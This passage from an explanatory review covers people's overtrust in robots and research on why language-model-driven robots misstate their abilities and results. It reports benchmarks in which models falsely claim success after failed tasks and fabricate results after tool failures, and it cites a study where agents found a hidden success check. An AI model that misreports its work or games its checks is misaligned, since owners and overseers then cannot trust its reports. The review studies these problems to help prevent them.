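In a companion paper, *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots* (2015), the same researchers analysed how the visitors explained their decisions. Twenty-six of the 40 said they had just followed instructions, including one who "thought it was odd but did not question the decision". Six expressed regret. Eight mentioned being in an experiment or said they would not normally behave this way. The researchers never asked about this directly, so they suspect that more people felt the same.

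Low trust ratings and obedience can be consistent. The robot had driven badly and mixed up selections, but the visitors carried out the odd requests themselves. A visitor could think the robot was a poor driver and still assume it knew what its owner wanted done with the letters. The experiment shows that a low trust rating doesn't guarantee caution, but it doesn't show whether the same visitor would have accepted a hot drink from a faulty gripper.

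### Following a robot through smoke

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) used a more alarming situation in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes how 42 volunteers, most of them college students, followed a robot to a conference room. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, which had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side. In some sessions, the robot first went into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice. In several others, it stopped moving and an experimenter told the volunteer that it had broken down.

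While the volunteers completed a survey behind a closed door, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the doorway they had come in through, which had exit signs.

All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, although it had guided half of them badly minutes before. In smaller follow-up tests, people questioned its directions only when it made obvious errors during the emergency. Even then, some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

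In the house experiment, people rated the robot lower but hardly changed how they acted. In the smoke experiment, people's actions didn't reflect the robot's recent record, but may well have reflected their beliefs about it. Alan Wagner, one of the researchers, told Georgia Tech that people seem to think such robots know more about the world than they do. A volunteer might also have reasoned that a robot with that label had special information about fires, even if it couldn't reliably find a conference room.

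Some volunteers may never have weighed the robot's advice against an alternative. Washburn and colleagues say only a third noticed the doorway they had entered through. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations the researchers considered. The volunteers may have realised they were in no real danger, or followed the robot to be polite or to complete the experiment.

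People seem to be less forgiving of a robot's mistakes when they see it on a screen. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017), people navigated a virtual maze and chose whether to use a robot guide. According to Georgia Tech, people in simulations without a realistic emergency did not trust a robot that had already made mistakes. *The impact of peoples personal dispositions and personalities on their trust*, a storyboard study of a home robot, found that trust depended on the size of the robot's error. People who say they would stop using a faulty robot may therefore keep following it when it is in front of them. Similarly, ratings of the filmed robot in Cha and colleagues' kitchen videos may be a poor guide to what people would do next to a real one.

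### Why a lower rating may not change behaviour

A rating can fall by any amount, but a person either asks the robot for a cup or doesn't. Suppose a successful errand is worth B to the owner and a failed one costs her C. If she thinks the chance of success is p, asking makes sense when

pB > (1 − p)C, or equivalently p > C / (B + C)

If a broken cup is three times as bad as a fetched cup is good, the user should ask the robot for the cup only if she thinks its chance of success is above 75%. Her estimate can fall from 95% to 80% without changing what she does, but a fall from 80% to 70% should make her stop asking. In the house experiment, the letters and the plant belonged to someone else, so visitors had little to lose by complying. Even a visitor with a poor opinion of the robot could have had enough confidence in it to comply.

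The owner can also overtrust the robot because she underestimates how bad a failure would be. She thinks it will hand over her tea safely 75% of the time, when the true rate is 10%. If she expects a spill to mean only mopping the floor, and considers that as bad as a successful handover is good, she needs at least a 50% chance of success, so she asks for the tea. If she expects a scald and considers it 19 times as bad, she needs at least a 95% chance, so she pours her own tea, even though she still thinks the robot would succeed 75% of the time.

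People do refuse robots when complying would obviously cause trouble. Washburn and colleagues had undergraduates follow a package-delivery robot through a university library to a door with a sign warning that opening it would set off an alarm. Nobody opened the door, even when the robot waited for a minute. When it nudged the door, all three people who saw this thought it was malfunctioning, and one ran back to the start to report it. But the robot communicated only through two sounds, so some people may have left the door shut because they didn't realize they were meant to open it.

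At Harvard, Serena Booth tested a robot that asked people to let it into a student residence. Lone individuals let it in during 19% of trials and groups during 71%, according to Harvard SEAS, the university's engineering school. Washburn and colleagues write that lone students were as likely as groups to admit the robot when it carried a box of cookies. In interviews afterwards, many of the people who had let it in recognised it as a security risk. These students may have viewed the robot accurately and let it in anyway, in which case correcting their beliefs would not have helped.

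People who obey a robot in a laboratory may also be responding more to the researcher than to the robot. In *Hit the Robot on the Head With This Mallet*, all but three participants agreed to hit a robot, although some felt bad about it or didn't want to. Their reasons included the influence of authority and a belief that hitting the robot was a necessary part of the experiment. If people will hit a robot because a researcher wants them to, some will probably obey a robot for the same reason.

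### Does speech change what people do?

Neither the house experiment nor the smoke experiment compared a fluent robot with a less fluent one. Krantz and colleagues compared a talking robot with a silent one, but they measured ratings, not behaviour.

Research suggests that a robot's tone has limited influence on compliance. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) reviews earlier experiments in which a playful or factual tone made no significant difference. Goetz and colleagues, however, found that people complied more when the robot's tone matched the seriousness of the task. Several other studies found that making the robot more humanlike had no significant effect.

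*Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* tested compliance over a longer period. Participants did a visual search task, and when they asked to stop, a coach repeatedly urged them to continue. They complied with a robot coach for up to 11 minutes, but complied less than with a human coach. The robot's human likeness had only weak effects. None of this is a test of a language model, since a robot can be playful, factual or humanlike without being able to hold a conversation.

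Washburn and colleagues came closer by comparing speech with simple sounds. On one route through the library, their robot signalled to some people with sounds alone, and to others it also said where it had stopped and where to deliver the package. Eight people who heard speech rated the clarity of the robot's communication at 4.75 out of 5, compared with 3.53 among 17 who heard only sounds. Those who heard speech also agreed more that the robot wanted what was best for them. Both groups rated its trustworthiness at 4.00.

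The researchers then asked whether people had noticed an emergency exit beside them. Six of the 14 individuals or groups in the sound condition had noticed it, and none of the six in the speech condition had. The researchers conclude that a more engaging robot draws people's attention away from their surroundings. The samples are too small to establish this. Even if speech had no effect, all six that noticed the exit would have been in the sound condition about 8% of the time. The possibility still deserves a larger test, because someone absorbed in conversation with a home robot might not notice that its gripper is slipping.

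People can also stop monitoring a machine that doesn't converse. Washburn and colleagues cite the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 while its driver was watching television on a phone.

Speech can influence behaviour in a simpler way, by making requests understandable. In a separate experiment by the same researchers, people did not understand the robot's request to open a door until it made the request in words. A robot with a language model can make many more requests than one that beeps. Its owner might therefore do more of what it asks without thinking more highly of it.

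### A responsive robot that runs on a language model

Heron and Lau (2026), in *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, tested two ways a robot with a language model could behave. Between November and December 2025, 29 people at Laurentian University in Canada worked with Misty II, a mobile social robot, to find a missing robot in a fictional mystery. No hidden operator repaired the conversation when it went wrong, and the researcher left the room.

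For about half of the participants, the robot was neutral. It gave basic guidance, answered direct questions and checked in briefly after long silences. For the others, it was responsive. It offered help unprompted, encouraged people and responded to signs of frustration. In the first puzzle, participants had to identify which of 24 suspects had taken a missing robot, and only the robot they were talking to could answer their yes-or-no questions. In the second, they worked out the missing robot's location from technical logs. They could ask the robot they were talking to for help, but it had no access to the logs or the answer.

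Heron and Lau measured trust afterwards with two questionnaires. One emphasised how people experienced working with the robot, and the other how well they thought it had performed. The table gives averages for the 24 sessions in which conversation was workable.

| Measure | Neutral robot (10 people) | Responsive robot (14 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced trust, out of 100 | 39 | 67 |
| Perceived trust, out of 100 | 59 | 77 |
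| Overall task accuracy | 60% | 66% |
| Identified the right suspect | 30% | 64% |
| Exchanges with helpful guidance from the robot | 68% | 84% |
| Number of exchanges | 34 | 33 |

Both differences in trust were statistically significant, but neither difference in accuracy was. People trusted the responsive robot more even though it took about a fifth longer to reply. Heron and Lau suggest that the quality and tone of the interaction affected trust more than task success did.

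However, the responsive robot was also more useful. Its contributions were unhelpful in only 2% of exchanges, compared with 8% for the neutral one, and twice as large a share of its partners found the suspect. With so few people, that last difference could be due to chance. Still, some of the additional trust may have been deserved, so the study does not show that the responsive robot caused overtrust. People who did worse on the tasks tended to rate the robot as more reliable, which may mean that trust was poorly calibrated, but Heron and Lau examined many correlations without correcting for the number of comparisons.

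In the other five sessions, speech recognition failed in more than 60% of exchanges. When Heron and Lau included these sessions, the responsive robot's estimated advantage fell from about 15 points to 7 in experienced trust and from about 13 to 7 in perceived trust. Both smaller estimates are compatible with no advantage. The responsive robot kept offering help during these breakdowns, but it couldn't adapt to people whose speech it didn't recognize.

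Breakdowns seemed to affect experienced trust more than perceived trust, as if people could stop enjoying the collaboration without concluding that the robot was incompetent. The data are too uncertain to confirm this. Assignment to groups was also not fully random, because when participants did not turn up, the researchers gave their replacements the next free slot.

In one physical task, politeness did not make up for a robot's errors, which seems to conflict with the idea that manner matters more than success. In *Politeness cannot make up for robots' errors*, people arranged coloured cubes that a small robot arm brought them. The arm either made errors or worked correctly, with polite or less polite messages. People may spot an error more easily when an arm delivers the wrong cube than when a conversation partner gives poor advice. If so, encouragement might improve people's opinion of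 a robot more when it helps with a puzzle than when it carries tea.

Heron and Lau's robot did no physical work, so their results don't show whether its manner changed what people expected of its body. The number of exchanges also doesn't show whether anyone followed bad advice. In the second puzzle, a researcher could have the robot give wrong advice at a known rate and count how often people follow it without checking the logs. With a robot arm, the researcher could compare each person's signed error with how closely that person watches the arm.

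### How an inflated view could cause harm

*Overtrusting robots* (Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues, 2021) points out that there is little research on what happens when people trust robots too much. Many of the possible harms are therefore easier to explain than to count.

**Contact and dropped objects.** A person who overestimates a robot may stand too close or put her hand in the wrong place. Pagliarani and colleagues warn that unclear signals about a robot's state can encourage both. They measure the safety margin for contact as

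ρ = 1 − F / F_max

where F is the force of the contact and F_max is the most that is acceptable for that person and situation. If the limit for a hand were 100 newtons, a contact of 60 newtons would give a margin of +0.4 and one of 130 newtons a margin of −0.3. An arm that looks soft can still exceed the limit if it moves fast or has a lot of mass behind it. The owner's beliefs do not change the limit, but they can change whether her hand is in the way.

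This formula does not cover heat, which Pagliarani and colleagues say needs its own criteria. A robot could touch its owner gently enough to pass the force test and still scald her with tea. Salem and colleagues describe nearly the same case, in which a person who relies too much on a robot ignores signs of a sensor failure and asks it to carry a hot drink.

An owner can also come to harm because she relies on a robot for a task and stops doing it herself. Washburn and colleagues give the example of a household robot that someone leaves on guard and that fails to identify an intruder. Similarly, a robot with a language model might agree to watch a pan on the stove, although nothing in its software checks the pan. An owner can see a robot drop a cup, but she may get no sign that the pan is unwatched until there is a fire, so ordinary experience is less likely to correct this kind of overtrust.

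Two of the requests in the house experiment involved a friend's laptop and account, and Salem and colleagues count breaches of privacy among the consequences of obeying the robot. The privacy at stake was the friend's, so the result does not show that people disclose their own secrets to robots. They separately mention trust in a robot's intentions, such as assuming that it won't send health information to a doctor without the user's knowledge. If a robot converses well, a person may tell it about her health without having any view of what its arm can do or knowing where the recording goes.

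**Understanding and feeling.** Believing that a robot understands or feels more than it does can cause harm if someone relies on it to recognise distress, or gives up something she wants in order to spare its feelings. Some of the people who agreed to hit a robot with a mallet didn't want to, so sympathy does not always decide what people do. But a researcher was asking them to do it, whereas an owner alone at home may have nobody encouraging her to ignore a robot that seems sad.

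### Children and older people

Young children may find it especially hard to work out what a talking robot can do. In *Towards a Child-Appropriate LLM for Child–Robot Conversation*, Rudenko, Norman and colleagues (2026) tested a system for a kindergarten robot with 51 questions about robots, such as "Can you walk?" The system used two small language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. It gave no direct reply to the question in 72.5% of its answers. Its answers contained 5.5 pieces of information on average, while preschool children can typically keep two or three in mind.

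A child who asks whether the robot can carry something might therefore miss an answer buried in the reply. When asked whether it liked being a robot, the system said it had no feelings like a child's, then said it enjoyed talking and learning. Rudenko and colleagues worry that claims that don't match a robot's body and behaviour will confuse children and weaken their trust.

An adult typed all the questions, so this study measured what the system said, not how children reacted. *What Thats Not a Chair!* tested children, who watched one robot make factual errors and another make none. They then trusted the accurate robot more, but only in some scenarios. Children can evidently learn from a robot's mistakes, but the experiment was about information, so it does not show whether they would keep their hands away from an unreliable gripper.

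For older people, the harms that Salem and colleagues describe are hypothetical. They imagine a person with dementia taking an overdose because a malfunctioning robot repeats a reminder for the same dose. They also mention that an unnoticed sensor failure in a hospital robot that lifts patients could cause serious injury. Nobody in their experiment was over 60, and most participants in the smoke experiment were students, so neither experiment shows how older people would act.

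Older participants in Tu and colleagues' study trusted the most humanlike faces most, and hospital patients in another study blamed themselves for a robot's misunderstandings. These findings give some reason for concern, but neither study tested whether older people relied on a robot's physical help. A mistake could also have worse consequences for an older person. Pagliarani and colleagues note that how severe an injury is depends partly on how well someone can pull away from the contact.

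### The cost of trusting too little

A robot can keep a bad reputation after its faults are fixed. Washburn and colleagues report that the US sent three remotely operated combat robots to Iraq in 2007. During earlier testing, the robots had moved unexpectedly because of a loose wire, a broken solder joint and an overheated motor. Engineers improved the design before the robots received safety certification, but soldiers still refused to take them on patrol.

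In a home, undertrust can harm a person's health as well as inconvenience her. Salem and colleagues give the example of someone who doesn't take her medicine when a robot reminds her because she doubts its competence. Heron and Lau also mention redundant oversight. An owner who stands beside the robot every time it fetches a cup saves little effort by using it.

A lively persona could make undertrust worse after a mistake. Researchers writing in Fortune (2026) report that people seem to judge an expressive robot's errors as social violations rather than technical malfunctions. They question the common assumption that a lifelike manner protects a robot's reputation. If they are right, an owner might take a dropped cup as a sign of carelessness and stop using the robot for tasks it does well.

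Undertrust does more harm to people who need the robot's help more. In the cup example, a success gains 1 and a failure loses 3, so at the true success rate of 85% each request gains 0.85 − 0.15 × 3, or 0.4, on average. The wary visitor misses this benefit because she guesses 25%, far below the 75% threshold for asking. Someone who finds walking painful might value a fetched cup at 3 instead of 1. Each request would then gain 0.85 × 3 − 0.15 × 3, or 2.1, on average, about five times as much. Her threshold would be lower, at 50%, but she still wouldn't ask if she guessed 25%.

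## Why do language models misdescribe the robots they speak for?

Engineers have good ways to steer a language model towards actions its robot can perform, but these methods check only the action, not the accompanying text. In 2026, leading models still reported success after most of their failures at physical tasks.

### False statements about abilities, plans and results

The invented home robot can make false claims about what it can do, what it will do and what it has done. When its owner asks for her tea, it says, "I can hand it to you safely," although it succeeds in 10% of attempts. When she asks it to watch a pan, it says, "I'll call you when it boils," but none of its programs is monitoring the pan. Later it says, "Your tea is on the table," but the mug is on the kitchen floor.

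Any one of these can be false while the others are true. The robot is good at fetching cups, so "I can fetch your cup" is a fair claim, and "I'll get it now" is true if it sets off. But if the cup slips out of the gripper on the way, "Here's your cup" is false. The robot's camera might be good enough to watch the pan, and the promise is false only because the robot hasn't started watching.

AI agents that work on computers make similar mistakes. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) sorts users' reports of what went wrong with such agents. The agent misdescribed what it did in 10.3% of the reports, misdescribed the state of its surroundings in 3.2%, and misdescribed its own tools or abilities in 3.1%. These figures don't show which mistake is most common, because a user may notice a missing file sooner than an exaggerated claim about ability.

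### Where the false statements come from

People wrote most of the text that language models learn from. *Trust in Language Grounding* (Bossens and Evers, 2022) points out that language systems learn from large collections of text without direct sensory experience. In that text, a person who agrees to pass someone a cup of tea has hands and can nearly always do it, so "Of course" is a likely reply to the request. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a language model that is told about a spill and offers to vacuum it up, although the robot it speaks for can't use a vacuum cleaner.

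The persona prompt could correct this, but only if the manufacturer puts the robot's limits in it. A prompt that only describes a cheerful household helper gives the model no reason to turn down a request for tea. In *Butter-Bench* (2025), a language model tried to take a wheeled robot down stairs, and began to avoid stairs once the researchers told it that the robot had wheels. The researchers add that nobody could list every such limit for a more complex robot. Telling the model not to make things up doesn't always work either. *Why Report Failed Interactions With Robots?!* describes a robot in a vehicle whose prompt told the language model not to make up details about the experiment, but the model still made up details about the set-up and the researchers when people asked the robot why it was there.

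Even a complete list of the robot's limits would not include its current condition. If the model receives no readings from the joints, gripper or battery, it is as likely to generate a promise to fetch a cup when the battery is flat as when it is full.

False reports of success often start in the skills themselves. A simple skill runs through a series of movements and returns "done", which means only that the program reached its last line. If the gripper closes on air, the skill still returns "done", and the model turns that into "Here's your tea." *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) measured a similar problem in software agents. When a tool failed, the agents made up a result, or a reason for not giving one, in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt. They reported the failure when the tool returned an explicit failure message. Adding one sentence to the prompt, naming a failure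 state, cut the false answers by roughly a factor of ten. A manufacturer could therefore easily prevent some false reports by making skills return "failed", but only for failures that the skill can detect.

### SayCan: usefulness times the chance of success

SayCan, built by Ahn and colleagues, was an early and influential system for grounding a language model. It ran on a wheeled robot with one arm and a two-fingered gripper, much like the invented home robot. The robot had a fixed set of skills, each with a short description such as "pick up the sponge".

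SayCan does not let the model write whatever it likes. For each skill, the model estimates how likely the description is as the next step towards what the user asked for. A separate program, trained on the robot's own successes and failures, looks at the camera image and estimates the chance that the skill would succeed now. SayCan multiplies the two:

score = usefulness × chance of success

The robot runs the skill with the highest score, adds it to the list of steps so far, and scores all the skills again. It stops when "done" gets the highest score.

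Suppose the home robot used SayCan when its owner asked for her tea.

| Skill | Usefulness | Chance of success now | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand her the tea | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Put the tea on the table beside her | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 |

The language model alone would choose to hand her the tea because that is closer to what she asked for. SayCan chooses the table, which scores four times as high.

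However, the formula treats a failed skill as making no progress, although a spill is worse than no progress. If an update raised the chance of a safe handover to 0.5, the handover would score 0.30 and the robot would hand her the tea, even though it would spill half the time. The scores also only rank skills against each other, so SayCan still picks the best one when every skill is likely to fail.

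Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan, which estimates each skill's chance of success before attempting it, on 101 instructions. In a mock kitchen, it chose a correct series of skills for 84% of them and carried out 74% successfully. Without the estimates, it planned correctly for only 67%. In a real kitchen, it planned correctly for 81% and succeeded at 60%, so about a quarter of the correct plans failed. SayCan had no separate check after each skill, so it might not detect that one had failed.

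### KnowNo: asking when more than one option is plausible

SayCan always acts, even when the request is ambiguous. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, which makes a robot ask a person when the language model's uncertainty about what to do is too high.

In KnowNo, the language model writes up to four possible next steps, and the software adds "an option not listed here". The model scores its confidence in each option, and KnowNo keeps every option above a threshold. If only one remains, the robot carries it out. If there are several, the robot asks the person to choose.

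The researchers set the threshold using practice scenes for which they know the right answer. Suppose they have 400 scenes and want the right option to meet the threshold at least 85% of the time. In the basic version of this method, called conformal prediction, they choose a threshold that the right option meets in 341 of the 400. The method works even if the model's confidence scores are poor, because a less reliable model leads to a lower threshold, which makes the robot ask for help more often. With GPT-3.5, the robot would have asked for help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for a better model.

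Suppose the threshold is 0.20 and someone says, "Put the bowl in the microwave," when there are two bowls on the counter. The model gives the plastic bowl 0.50 and the metal one 0.35. Both are above the threshold, so the robot asks which bowl the person means. If the person had said "the plastic bowl", the scores might be 0.90 and 0.04, and the robot would go ahead.

In an office kitchen with a target of 85%, KnowNo's robot chose correctly in 87% of trials but completed the task in only 76%. In the other 11%, the arm failed to carry out the correct choice. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee assumes the robot can carry out whatever the model proposes. KnowNo therefore addresses uncertainty about what people want, not about what the robot can do. If the kitchen has only one mug of tea, the home robot has no reason to ask anything, so it would try to hand over the tea and probably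 spill it.

### How newer systems tell the model about its body

By 2026, general language models were controlling robots by calling tools and writing programs, which let them issue a far wider range of commands than SayCan's fixed list of skills allowed. Engineers therefore had to find other ways to supply the models with information about the robot's body.

One proposed remedy is to give the model a written description of the robot's body. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) proposes an "Embodiment Profile", a short document that lists how far the robot can reach, what it can sense and its limits in moving and handling objects. The software keeps the document available to the model throughout the session, and engineers replace it when the model is used with a different body.

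A written profile can go out of date, and some of its facts change faster than others. *Know Your Body* (2026) separates a lasting model of the body from measurements of its current state and from what the robot has learned by acting. If the robot changes its grip on a mug, the software discards its record of how the mug sits in the gripper but keeps its model of the fingers. The same separation would help a robot talk about itself, because "I'm holding your mug" depends on a measurement that may be wrong a second later, unlike "I can lift mugs", which depends on the body and past experience.

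Other systems check the model's plans or commands. Before the robot starts, *VerifyLLM* (2025) checks the plan for missing, misplaced and redundant steps, but the paper reports that the system still needs a better way to match plans to the robot's abilities. *Multimodal-Language-Model-Driven Interaction and Companionship for Service Robots in Elderly-Care Facilities* (2026) restricts the model to an approved list of actions. If the model commands the robot to go somewhere during an emergency, the software blocks the command and the robot asks the user for clarification.

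### Do models recognise requests that a robot can't carry out?

Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026), in *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, tested this with 1,250 photographs from robot datasets and 6,069 instructions they thought a robot should not carry out as given. Some instructions mentioned an object that wasn't there or a physically impossible action, and another 1,067 required an ability the robot lacked, such as finding out whether an orange smelled bad. The prompt told each model that it could see through a camera, handle objects and move around. A model passed if it refused, asked a question or otherwise held back.

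| Model | Held back, all instructions | Held back, missing ability |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.0% | 44.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.4% | 17.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 18.8% | 7.2% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 16.5% | 19.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.9% | 8.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 9.2% | 9.5% |

Google's Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, which is designed to plan for robots, did worse overall than the company's general model. The robot had no sense of smell or touch, but GPT-5.4 often planned as if it did, for example by proposing to take an item to an odour sensor or squeeze an object to feel whether it was soft. More reasoning didn't reliably help. GPT-5.4 Mini held back on 14.8% of all instructions with low reasoning effort and on 9.8% with high effort, perhaps because it had more chances to think of a workaround.

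On a subset of 1,000 instructions, a better prompt increased how often Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 held back, from 18.2% to 90.8% of the time. The ordinary prompt had told the model to respond as a robot attempting the task, while the better one described holding back as a valid response and listed when to do it. Much of the poor performance in the table may therefore come from how the models interpreted the task, rather than from an inability to recognise the problem.

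The 90.8% probably overstates how well the new prompt works, because the prompt described the same kinds of problem as the test. The benchmark also contained no instructions that the robot should simply have followed, so a model that refused every request would have scored 100%. In practice, a robot that refuses too much is useless. *VLN-NF* (2026) shows that giving a navigating robot the option of answering "not found" can make it give up too early. Some of Yeke and colleagues' instructions were also merely vague. A person who says "move the wooden block" when there are several may be happy for the robot to pick one.

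The test also covers only abilities that a robot either has or lacks. The home robot can hand over hot tea, but it succeeds only about one time in ten. A model could identify every impossible request in the benchmark and still agree to this one, because identifying it as a bad idea requires information about how often the robot succeeds.

The controller that moves the arm is unlikely to reject an invalid instruction if the language model doesn't. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (Hou, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested eight vision-language-action models in simulation, changing the instructions for ordinary tasks so that they contradicted themselves, referred to missing objects, described the scene wrongly or asked for something physically impossible. One controller, π0.5, completed the original task in 94.5% of trials with a valid instruction and still completed it in 77.2% of trials with an invalid one.

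OpenVLA, an older controller, completed the original task in only 22.5% of the invalid trials, but in the rest it failed at the task rather than declining it. In trials where it could do the valid version and failed the invalid one, its arm still completed, on average, about 69% of its usual approach to the object. Telling the controllers to check whether the instruction made sense had mixed effects. For one of them, it reduced success on valid tasks by 38.8 percentage points, a larger drop than on invalid tasks.

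### Do models report failure truthfully?

*Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,000 episodes in simulated houses. The models saw only the robot's camera view and received no signal that an action had worked. They were supposed to end each episode with a report, which the researchers' software compared with the true state of the house.

Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a false report in 24.6% of episodes, GPT-5.4 in 54.0% and Claude Sonnet 4 in 69.9%. In the ten models the researchers analysed most closely, between 65% and 88% of false claims of success came when the robot had made no progress. Other models had the opposite problem of not reporting. InternVL3.5-38B ended 66.1% of its episodes without a report, including some in which it had already completed the task and kept moving.

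The researchers then gave the models two simple signals that a real body can supply: whether an object was too far away to reach and whether something was blocking the robot's path. The share of tasks that Gemini 3.1 Pro completed and correctly reported rose by 13 percentage points, and its false reports fell by 9 points. Claude Sonnet 4's false reports fell by 23 points, but the share of tasks it completed and correctly reported rose by less than one point, partly because it more often gave no report. GPT-5.4 still gave false reports in about half of its episodes. A lack of information from the body is therefore one cause of false reports, but supplying it does not solve the problem for every model.

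Newer models have the same weakness. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on 30 simulated tasks, such as inserting a graphics card or finding a fake coin with a balance, and varied how the models controlled the robot arms. The models could look through the cameras at any time and had to decide when they had finished. Claude Opus 5.5 claimed success in 82.1% of the episodes it failed, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 70.9% of its failed episodes.

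A user therefore learns little about whether a task succeeded from a model's claim that it has finished. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in about 70% of all episodes and in 74% of those where it said it had finished. For GPT-6 Astra, the figures were about 72% and 78%.

A report of "done" is even less informative when the robot usually fails. Suppose the home robot reports every success and also claims success after 82% of its failures. In 100 attempts to hand over tea, it would truthfully report 10 successes and falsely report 74, so only 12% of its success reports would be true. For cups, with 85 successes and about 12 false claims, 87% would be true. An owner who learns to trust the robot's reports about cups will be misled about the tea.

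The models often had the evidence they needed to recognise that they had failed. Bai and colleagues showed a model in a fresh session the last images from many of the failed episodes and asked whether the task had succeeded. It recognised 70.2% of Claude Opus 5.5's false claims and 80.9% of GPT-6 Astra's. The models had made most of their false claims without looking at the scene again.

The researchers also tried automatic checks on each grasp and placement. With no checks, the models claimed success in 14 of 16 failed episodes (87.5%). When the software reported failed actions, they did so in 13 of 16 (81.2%), and when it also retried those actions, in 15 of 20 (75.0%). The checks thus prevented at most one false claim. With retries, the models made one more false claim than with no checks, and the rate fell only because more episodes failed.

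This seems to conflict with the finding that software agents are honest when their tools report failure. The difference is probably that a robot's tools report whether each action succeeded, not whether the whole task did. A robot can grasp and release three dominoes without a fault and still place them too far apart to knock each other over. The task has then failed, but no tool reports a failure. A robot needs to check the result its owner asked for as well as each movement.

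All of these figures on false claims come from simulation. Bai and colleagues also ran 650 episodes on a real arm, where success on five matched tasks fell from 80.0% in simulation to 39.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 75.4% to 56.9% for GPT-6 Astra. In one episode, a program placed three dominoes without checking their spacing and wrongly reported that the job was complete. Real robots fail more often, so if models are as likely to claim success after a failure as they are in simulation, owners will hear more false reports than the simulations suggest.

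### A grounded planner can still say false things

SayCan, KnowNo and the care home's approved list of actions all apply when the software chooses what the robot does, but the robot's speech may bypass that step. In the tea example, SayCan would send the arm to the table. But if the manufacturer lets a language model handle the conversation separately, the robot might still say, "I'll pass it to you now," which would be false even though the plan was well grounded.

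Some sentences involve no action. "Yes, I can carry hot drinks" answers a question, so there are no skills to score and no command to block. "I'll watch the pan" sounds like an action, but if the robot has no skill for watching pans, the planner may do nothing. The owner hears a promise, but the safety check doesn't flag it because it never received a command.

*Defining and Monitoring Complex Robot Activities via LLMs and Symbolic Reasoning* (2025) tested how accurately a robot following a formal plan answered questions at different moments in 90 runs. The researchers extracted the facts from each answer and compared them with the true state. Although the system had an exact plan, its answers included invented facts and omitted true ones. It did better on recent events and the near future than on more distant events.

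Better grounding could even make false statements harder to notice. An owner whose robot always chooses sensible actions has good reason to believe what it says, including its answers about things the planner never checked.

### What it would take to check speech

To check speech, the software would have to hold back each sentence until it had found the claims in it and compared each claim with a suitable record.

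| What the robot is about to say | What the software has to look up | What makes the record out of date |
|---|---|---|
| "I can hand you your tea" | Success rate for handing over hot drinks in similar kitchens | A software update or a worn gripper |
| "I'll call you when the pan boils" | Whether a program is watching the pan and can detect boiling | The program stops or the camera turns away |
| "Your tea is on the table" | An image taken after the gripper let go of the mug | Someone moves the mug |

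If the record contradicts the claim, or there is no record, the software must stop the sentence or have the model rewrite it. (Which wording works best with users is a separate question.)

Claims in a robot's speech are hard to find because some are only implied. "Of course!" states no facts about the robot, but in reply to a request for tea it implies that the robot can bring some and promises that it will. "Careful, it's hot" implies that the robot is holding the mug. A robot may also deliver the tea but say it has checked the temperature when it has no thermometer. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) similarly notes that software agents can complete a job but misdescribe its details. It cites advice to tie their reports to records of the commands that ran and to checks of the results.

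Engineers could avoid this problem by not letting the language model write the most important sentences. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes a system in which a language model turns a request into a formal plan, and fixed rules turn the plan back into English for the user to confirm or correct. Because the rules always produce the same sentence from the same plan, the description cannot drift from it. The description can still be wrong about what will happen, since the robot's arm may be too unsteady to hand over the tea as planned. The home robot could use such sentences to make promises and report results, and use the language model for open conversation about things like crosswords.

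The checker must also be very accurate when failures are common. Suppose it catches 70% of false reports, about as many as the fresh session caught for Claude Opus 5.5, and never blocks a true one. Of the 74 false reports about tea, 22 would get through, alongside the 10 true ones. Then 31% of the reports reaching the owner would be true, up from 12% but still low. For nine in ten to be true, the checker could miss only one of the 74 false reports.

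A second language model may not be a reliable check on whether the robot succeeded. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) warns that models that judge images tend to be biased towards success, and it recommends an independent check that the agent cannot access. In one study it cites, agents found a hidden success check within a single session. If the robot is serving tea, a weight sensor in a coaster could be more reliable than a second model judging a photograph, although it would detect a half-empty mug only if the weight of the full mug were known.

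Researchers could test these methods by letting people talk freely to a robot with a grounded planner, then comparing every claim in the transcript with the robot's logs and test results. They would need to count false claims about abilities, plans and results separately, because a better camera might reduce false reports without affecting promises. They would also need to count the true sentences that the checker blocked, because a robot that never says anything about itself would make no false claims, but its owner would have to learn what it can do by trial and error.

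## When is a robot's self-presentation dishonest?

A robot's self-presentation is everything in its speech, voice, looks and movement that indicates to users what it is and what it can do. It can mislead people without anyone lying. When the invented home robot promises to hand over hot tea, its language model may have no information about the gripper. The manufacturer has less excuse, because it can test the arm, ask owners what they expect it to do, and compare their answers with the test results.

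### What a robot can mislead people about

In *Robot Betrayal*, the philosopher John Danaher (2020) defines robot deception in a way that applies whether or not the robot has intentions. On his definition, a robot deceives when it uses a signal, such as a sentence, a gesture or a humanlike feature, in a way that breaks the expectations people normally attach to that signal, and this serves an ulterior end of the robot or of someone else. He then sorts deception by what the signal is about.

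| Danaher's term | What the robot misleads people about | Example from the home robot |
|---|---|---|
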